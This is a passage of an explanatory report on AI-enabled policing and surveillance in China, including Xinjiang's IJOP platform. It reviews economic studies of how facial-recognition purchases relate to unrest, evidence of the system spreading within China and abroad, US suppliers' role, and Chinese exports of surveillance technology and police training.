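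The economists first tested whether these agencies buy the technology because of unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Fast-growing cities might have more of both, so the economists used the weather to rule this out. Thunder or rain can affect whether people turn out on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in China, but it has no obvious connection to what the police were planning to buy. When the economists counted only the unrest that the weather predicted, the effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

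It is more difficult to test whether the purchases reduce unrest. Police buy more where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether weather that favours protest leads to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology. Leaving out the other factors they controlled for, the model is

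unrest = a × weather + b × (weather × past purchases)

With all the controls included, a is 0.95 and b is −0.27. In a prefecture with average past purchases, a one-standard-deviation rise in favourable weather raises unrest by 0.95 standard deviations. If past purchases are one standard deviation above average, the same weather raises unrest by 0.68 standard deviations, more than a quarter less. Where agencies had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the weather's effect on unrest fell by at least half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did facial recognition bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks. These last two findings make it less likely that the result just reflects richer or better-run cities.

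This is good evidence that the technology helps the police, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The margin of error on b runs from about −0.51 to −0.02, so the true effect could be very small. The purchases, unlike the weather, are not random, and police who buy facial recognition may also do other things that discourage protest. The economists tested some alternative explanations, including police hiring and local politicians' career incentives, and none explained the result.

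The main analysis also leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost 40 per cent of Xinjiang's public security contracts for AI. The study is therefore a better guide to the rest of China than to Xinjiang. That is mostly an advantage here, because the rest of China has no comparable camps. However, the events in the data are local protests and demands, and a government can face fewer of those without being any safer from a coup or a split in its leadership. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's political stability rests primarily on AI "(yet)".

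Their other main finding bears more directly on whether such a regime could last. Companies that won a public security contract after a period of unrest had produced about ten more software products two years later, an increase of 49 per cent, and some of these were for commercial customers. Economists have usually expected autocracy to stifle innovation, which should leave a repressive state behind its rivals in the long run. If repression instead funds better AI, and better AI makes repression easier, that reason to expect it to fall behind is weaker. The economists note that this cycle is not inevitable, because companies may still fear that the state will seize what they build.

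### Whether AI can do the officials' work

The same data already show some replacement of people. A year after police departments bought facial recognition, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs instead of patrol jobs. The technology reduced work on the street but added some in the office, because someone has to look at the results.

Amodei's argument is about conscience as well as labour, but in Xinjiang exhaustion seems to have limited officials more than reluctance did. The official who described the random arrests and faked checks attributed the faking to the workload and did not mention moral objections. The essay in The New York Review of Books suggests that software makes such work easier to live with, because an officer who fills in a form can regard it as routine and leave the decision to the system. AI could still remove exhaustion as a limit,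 and villagers would then lose the protection of faked checks. Reluctance may matter more when a government orders soldiers to fire on a crowd, which is why Clare and Amodei both worry about autonomous weapons.

AI could also change what the police look for. The IJOP relied on crude signs such as electricity use or rarely using the front door, partly because nobody could read everything that 13 million people wrote. Amodei imagines a powerful AI that reads billions of conversations and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. Language models can already read messages in bulk. Inferring unspoken disloyalty is harder, and the list would contain many mistakes, but police who detain people when suspicion "cannot be ruled out" may use it anyway.

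There is some evidence that Chinese authorities are moving in this direction. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes how the state is using AI in censorship, policing and the courts. According to a CNN report on the study, Yeung's *China's censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems*, the uses include predicting demonstrations and monitoring the moods of prison inmates. Mood monitoring deserves the same doubt as the "emotion recognition" cameras in Xinjiang, since a police force can buy such a product whether or not it works. The evidence on censorship is firmer because ASPI tested it directly. Its researchers gave Chinese language models 200 politically sensitive images and found censorship built into several layers of the systems. Software is taking over censorship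 work that China has long paid large numbers of people to do. That work is done entirely on screens, though, and the state still needs people to go to homes and guard the camps.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) documents the most direct link between language models and the surveillance of Uyghurs. The company banned a ChatGPT user, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, who had asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The tool would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people they classed as high-risk and "Uyghur-related" were travelling. The proposal did not define the category. Another banned user asked for project plans and promotional materials for a tool that would scan foreign social media for extremist speech and for political, ethnic and religious content.

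OpenAI could not confirm that any government body had used either tool, and it describes its findings as a limited snapshot of what seemed to be individuals' use of ChatGPT, not large-scale adoption by institutions. The user wanted ChatGPT's help with the paperwork for the travel tool, which would not necessarily need a language model itself. Matching bookings against a police list is the kind of simple comparison the IJOP was already making in 2017.

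## Whether the system has spread within China and abroad

Some parts of Xinjiang's surveillance system, such as a tool that checks travel bookings against a police list, would be easy to copy, but most would not. People who say that China exports the system, as Andersen predicted it would, can therefore mean very different things. They could mean that Chinese companies sell cameras and other components, or that they sell an integrated police platform, which combines cameras, identity records and analysis software in one command centre. They could also mean that Chinese police teach foreign officers their methods, or that another government has reproduced the whole system of control, including the camps and the officials who stay in people's homes. There is good evidence of the sales and the teaching, but no good evidence that any government abroad has reproduced the whole system.

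### Elsewhere in China

Human Rights Watch found that the basic designs in Xinjiang resemble those of police systems across China, and that Xinjiang had gone furthest in using them. The designs have a common origin. Around 2000 the Ministry of Public Security began the Golden Shield Project to link police databases nationwide, and in 2003 it started to adopt "intelligence-led policing", which British police had pioneered in the 1990s. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2017) describes "Police Cloud" systems designed to track activists, dissidents and ethnic minorities and predict what they will do. A platform in another province that looks like the IJOP may therefore have grown out of the same national programs rather than been copied from Xinjiang.

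The most likely copy of Xinjiang's system is in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, which has China's highest concentration of Hui, a Muslim but not Turkic people. According to a procurement document from January 2020, CETC, the company behind Xinjiang's IJOP, built an IJOP there for RMB 280.98 million, or nearly US$43 million. Human Rights Watch called this "preliminary evidence" that the system was in use outside Xinjiang, but could not tell what the police did with it. The authorities in Ningxia have closed mosques and Arabic-language schools, which they could do without an IJOP. The contract is good evidence that CETC sold the platform a second time, but it is not evidence that Ningxia has camps.

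Within Xinjiang, the IJOP has spread to other parts of the government. Officials have used its data to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief. In Turpan they used it to choose politically reliable people for a "labour transfer" scheme, which sends Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China, often under coercion.

More recent evidence comes from Tibet. *Weaponising Big Data* (2024), by the Tibet research group Turquoise Roof, uses procurement notices to describe a platform that merges data from existing police systems into one database, built on software from the US company Oracle. The platform's name refers to organised crime, but the group links it to a campaign that also treats moderate religious expression and advocacy for the Tibetan language as crimes. Police at checkpoints in both Tibet and Xinjiang use devices that extract data from phones. The group accepts that the two regions'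 systems may differ, so the evidence shows a similar approach but not necessarily the same product.

The Associated Press (2025) reported that police across China have tagged tens of thousands of people as troublemakers and use digital surveillance to stop them from leaving their province or sometimes their home. Xinjiang's checkpoints restrict people in the same way, but the system there has affected a much larger share of people. Even 100,000 tagged people would be one in 14,000 of China's population, whereas the camps may have held one in 13 of Xinjiang's Turkic Muslims.

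### American technology in Chinese policing

Some of this technology originally came from abroad. The Associated Press concluded that US companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state and sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to its police, government and surveillance companies. The investigation drew on interviews with more than 100 sources, tens of thousands of documents and several leaks, according to *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role*.

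The clearest link to Xinjiang is i2, an IBM program for analysing connections between people, phones and events. The Associated Press's *Takeaways from AP's investigation* cites leaked emails showing that IBM's agents in China sold i2 to the Xinjiang police during the 2010s. One of these agents, Landasoft, later copied i2 and used the copy to build its own predictive policing system. That system marked several hundred thousand people as possible terrorists.

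IBM replied that it has no knowledge of anyone abusing its older systems today, and that any such misuse would be "entirely outside of IBM's control". Other companies had responded to earlier reports by saying that they did not know, or were not responsible for, how customers used their technology. This defence is reasonable for a general-purpose database but weaker for software that helps police map a suspect's contacts, especially after repeated warnings from the US Congress. But Landasoft's copying also shows that a supplier may have little control, because the police no longer need the original seller once a local company can reproduce the program.

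### Counting the countries that buy

Estimates of how many countries use Chinese surveillance technology vary with the type of technology counted. A research review, *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries*, lists estimates of 47 to 65 countries for AI surveillance, at least 80 for platforms that integrate data, and over 100 for "smart city" projects. Greitens (2020) reached the figure of 80 in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* by searching company, government and media reports in four languages for adoptions since 2008.

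A newer count, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), runs to 2021. The economists, who also wrote the "AI-tocracy" study, found that China had sold facial recognition AI to 83 of the world's 100 largest economies, while the United States had sold it to 57. These figures include some sales to private businesses, and a country counts after a single deal. They are evidence about the sale of components and, in some cases, integrated platforms.

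### Who buys from China, and when

Beraja and colleagues began their dataset with 1,300 sources from a think-tank report on AI surveillance, but only 313 described real trade deals. They then searched for deals by every surveillance AI company in a large financial database. Software picked out the likely ones and research assistants checked them. The result was 1,636 deals, 250 of them by Chinese exporters and 215 by American ones.

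China exports a great deal of everything, so the economists used its trade in other advanced goods, such as robotics and genomics, as a baseline. For each kind of good, they took the chance that China sells to an autocracy or weak democracy and subtracted the chance that it sells to a mature democracy, allowing for the buyer's wealth and distance. China's political bias in surveillance AI is then

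bias = gap for surveillance AI − gap for other advanced goods

This was 22 percentage points for China, with a margin of error from about 2 to 42, and close to zero for the United States.

The raw numbers are less striking. Mature democracies averaged 1.6 deals with Chinese suppliers, and other countries averaged 2.2. Mature democracies averaged 18.2 deals with suppliers from all countries, compared with 8.5 for other countries. Mature democracies are richer and buy more of this technology, mostly from outside China.

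The timing of the purchases is better evidence of motive. In autocracies and weak democracies, when unrest rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a deal for Chinese surveillance AI in the same year rose by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points. The margin of error is wide enough that the true effect could be close to zero. But the economists found no such pattern in mature democracies, in purchases of American surveillance AI or in purchases of other advanced Chinese goods. They found a similar pattern for Chinese weapons, which suggests that some governments were looking for ways to put down unrest.

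Elections also became less free and fair in the autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest. Beraja and colleagues think the purchases and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten control, and they do not claim that the technology caused the decline. They found a similar but less certain decline among countries that bought from the United States.

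They also compared how many of these countries later became consolidated democracies. Only 1 of the 21 heavier importers did, compared with 5 of the 23 lighter ones. This fits the idea that the technology helps regimes stay in power, but six cases are very few. If those six had been spread at random among the 44 countries, there would have been about a one in nine chance that at most one was a heavier importer.

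### Supply and demand

Local demand must matter if governments buy when they face unrest, but it does not explain why they buy from China. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) have restricted such sales. These restrictions are unlikely to be the main reason, because the pattern already existed in a weaker form before the first of them in 2018. Countries that receive Chinese aid were not more likely to buy either. The economists could not test whether the Chinese government subsidises the exports.

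Two other studies weigh politics and price differently. Greitens, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), reports that the closeness of a country's strategic partnership with China is the strongest predictor of whether it receives Chinese surveillance technology. Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), found that projects by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, went mainly to populous and poorer countries that already received Chinese aid. Once they controlled for such factors, autocracies were no more likely than democracies to get a project. Their results probably differ from those of Beraja and colleagues because the products were different. Most of Huawei's projects were for communications, which has more uses than facial recognition, and many governments want a phone network that costs up to 30 per cent less than a competitor's.

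### What Chinese police teach abroad

China also trains foreign police, which sales figures don't capture. *China's Foreign Police Training* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz, 2025) documents 863 training events for police and security forces from 138 countries between 2000 and 2025. These figures overstate China's reach in some places, since Western European countries mostly sent one or two officers to learn Chinese. A typical course brings about two dozen officers to a Chinese police college for up to three weeks of lectures, often on drug investigations.

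In 2024 Xinjiang Police College taught Pakistani police about "China's preventive counter-terrorism struggle in Xinjiang and its effectiveness", alongside intelligence work, internet security and Sun Tzu's *Art of War*. An instructor at the college had recommended confidentiality requirements for courses with sensitive content in 2022, so there may be similar courses that were not made public.

Chinese police have also taught neighbourhood control, which in Xinjiang depended more on people than on software. In 2025 a Chinese team spent 190 days in Solomon Islands and visited more than 70 communities to promote the "Fengqiao experience", a Mao-era model of community policing and social control. Greitens and colleagues say the effect of all this training on the countries that receive it is largely unknown.

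### The Geedge leak and US export restrictions

In September 2025, a leak of more than 100,000 documents exposed the business of Geedge Networks, a company co-founded by Fang Binxing, an architect of the "Great Firewall" that censors China's internet. The research group InterSecLab analysed the documents and found that Geedge had contracts with Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one country it could not identify. According to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025), employees in China manage the clients' systems remotely, and students at a Chinese research laboratory have had access to data about internet users in those countries.

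Geedge also runs test projects in Xinjiang, Fujian and Jiangsu to improve its products, so work in Xinjiang may benefit customers abroad. But its products inspect internet traffic and can block websites and virtual private networks, while the IJOP can prompt officials to visit someone's home because of their electricity use.

Lantern (2025) reports that Sandvine, a Western supplier of internet filtering equipment, left Pakistan in 2023, and that Geedge then took over work on the national firewall, reportedly reusing some of Sandvine's hardware. Lantern attributes Sandvine's exit to US sanctions and concludes that such departures create openings for Chinese companies.

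The main US measure against the companies tied to Xinjiang is the Entity List, which stops suppliers from sending them American technology without a licence. Turquoise Roof's *A Long Shadow* (2025) notes that Washington put Meiya Pico, iFlytek and SenseTime on it in 2019 over abuses against Uyghurs. Six years later, procurement records showed that Meiya Pico, which makes tools that extract data from phones, was to equip Tibet's police college with a digital forensics laboratory and a training environment for hacking. The company clearly kept its police customers in China despite the listing. It probably helped that an Israeli competitor, Cellebrite, has reportedly left the Chinese market.

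The United States has also sanctioned the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, yet RFE/RL found their cameras at military bases in Romania and at special police headquarters in Hungary. The Entity List limits what the companies can buy from American suppliers, not what they can sell to Europeans, so the presence of their cameras in Europe does not prove that the list failed. The list might have made their products worse or more expensive, but none of these cases measures that effect.

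### What buyers can do with the technology

The effects of buying Chinese technology seem to depend on a country's political system, which suggests that the technology alone is not enough to produce control like Xinjiang's. Carter and Carter studied its effect on milder forms of control, using 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They compared what happened in each recipient country with an estimate, based on countries without such projects, of what would have happened without Huawei. The projects increased digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, filtering and the punishment of people for what they posted online in autocracies, but had no detectable effect in democracies.

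This is better evidence that the technology causes repression than the trade study offers, although it concerns telecommunications more than police platforms. It also concerns a much less extensive form of control than Xinjiang's. A government can shut down the internet without identifying anyone, but the IJOP needed identity numbers, biometric records and more than a million officials to visit homes.

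Many buyers have far fewer resources. According to Carter and Carter, Uganda's first "Safe City" system, which Huawei was still finishing in 2016, consisted of 20 cameras at ten points in Kampala. A description of the project compared it to equipment that had improved police efficiency in Urumqi. In 2018, Ugandan police put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, an opposition leader, and needed Huawei engineers to help them use it. The spyware was enough to follow one politician, but watching a whole population would take accurate records of where people live and which phones they use, and enough police to act on the alerts.

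Venezuela came closer to linking everything to one card. The Chinese company ZTE helped the government create a "fatherland card", with a database that holds people's party membership, social media use, finances and medical history. The government appears to use it to direct benefits to its supporters and monitor dissidents. The platform is integrated and has a clear political purpose, but it works largely through access to benefits rather than checkpoints and camps.

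Courts and prosecutors also make a difference. Costa Rica was the fourth-largest recipient of Huawei projects. In 2018 its president quietly set up a unit that collected confidential personal data from other government bodies. Prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020, senior officials resigned, and the president closed the unit. Uganda's government ignored laws against such surveillance and passed new ones that gave it more freedom to monitor people. In 2019 its security forces ordered a $126 million facial recognition system from Huawei.
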